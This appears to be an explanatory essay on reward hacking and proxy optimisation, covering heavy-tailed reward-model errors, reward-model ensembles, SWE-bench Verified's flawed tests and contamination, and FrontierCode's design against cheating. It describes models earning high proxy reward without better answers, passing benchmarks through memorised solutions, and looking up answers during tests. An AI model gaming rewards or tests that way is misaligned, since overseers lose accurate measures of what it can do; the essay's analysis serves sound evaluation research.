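When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, limiting drift may not help at all. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that there is then always a way of answering that earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward with low drift and low true reward. Suppose a freak answer scores 10 million points and the original model gives it once in a billion times. If training raises this to once in a million, the average score rises by about 10 points. The model's answers are no better, and the KL divergence is less than 0.00001 because the model behaves as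 before nearly all the time.

Developers can also train several reward models and trust an answer only if all of them score it highly. Suppose a developer uses the lower score from two reward models like the one that overrates one answer in 10,000. If their faults are independent, both overrate the same answer only once in 100 million, and choosing the best of 10,000 answers is almost perfectly safe. But if the models share half their faults, the average quality of the chosen answer is only about 0.80, compared with 0.68 for a single model. Reward models trained on the same people's choices probably share many faults. Neth adds that using more proxies doesn't help with something that none of them measures.

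Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend changing the proxy as conditions change. In their model, this can lead to the best achievable state if the proxy always includes the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the robot holds the others constant. As Neth objects, this requires knowing how much each attribute matters at every stage and being able to measure all of them. The more modest lesson, that people should revise a proxy when they learn what it misses, applies well to the tests AI developers use to compare their models.

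### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for measuring what an AI model can do. For a coding benchmark, the target is usually how useful the model would be to a software team, and the proxy is the share of tasks it completes. Even without training on a benchmark, developers can optimize for it by choosing the model version that scores best, and using scores to advertise the model gives them a reason to do so.

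SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from bugs that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 public Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass hidden tests that check whether the bug is gone and the rest of the code still works. In 2024, experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks for OpenAI, which kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. This subset became a standard measure of progress.

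In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many tests reject correct solutions. The company examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task could be passed only by a program with a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description, such as fixes for two other faults that the original programmer had dealt with at the same time.

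These percentages apply only to tasks that were hard for o3, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4% of 138 tasks is 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed these 82 and solved every other task would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

The second reason is *contamination*, which means that the models' training data included the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Contamination can happen without cheating, because the projects are public and developers train their models on public code.

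The two faults are worse together. A skilled programmer who has never seen the "get_annotation" task will probably fail it, but a model that remembers the original solution can pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. As models approached the highest score that skill alone could earn, further gains increasingly depended on memory. Random errors in a benchmark matter little when scores are low and models differ a lot, but a great deal when all the leading models are near the top.

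### What FrontierCode grades

Even a perfect test of whether code works omits much of what a software team wants. Code that passes every test can still be hard to read, or can change files unrelated to the problem. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by the research organisation METR, which found that software project maintainers would often reject code from models that score well on benchmarks of whether code works. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, therefore assesses whether a maintainer would accept the change into the project.

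Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria for the first version, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are *blockers*, which a solution must meet to get any points. The rest, such as readability, add to the score. Several of the methods answer particular weaknesses of older benchmarks:

- Models have to write tests of their own, and these must fail on the original, faulty code. A test that passes whatever the code does earns nothing.
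- Limits on which files and how many lines a solution may change penalise unnecessary alterations.
- A language model adapts the hidden tests to the names a solution uses, so that a correct program doesn't fail over a name like "get_annotation".
- A language model also reviews the style and design of the code against the maintainer's instructions.

Before a task is accepted, its author must first try to get a passing score with a bad solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and then try to write a good solution that the criteria wrongly reject. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommends in place of SWE-bench Verified. Models can also cheat by looking up the answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the next version allows legitimate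 use of the internet but gives a score of zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, draws on more projects than version 1.1 and includes security fixes and work to make programs faster. It sets stricter requirements for correctness, design and thoroughness. The model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. The table shows how six AI models scored on both versions.

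| AI model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The gap between the best and worst models grew from less than eight points on the old version to almost 22 on the new one, and SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Harder tasks could explain this if the models differ mainly in how they handle large changes. Alternatively, some developers may have become better at the kind of task in the old version than at software work in general. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

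People who replace a benchmark once models do well on it are often accused of moving the goalposts. Neth defends the practice as a reasonable way to update an imperfect proxy. The new proxy also has weaknesses. Part of FrontierCode's grade comes from a language model's assessment of the code, so a developer who trained a model to score well on that assessment would be optimising against something very like a reward model.

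Cognition has no plans to publish FrontierCode's tasks, which helps keep the solutions out of training data. But OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified only because it could examine the tasks and tests. Outsiders can't do this with FrontierCode, so they have to rely on Cognition and the maintainers to find its mistakes.
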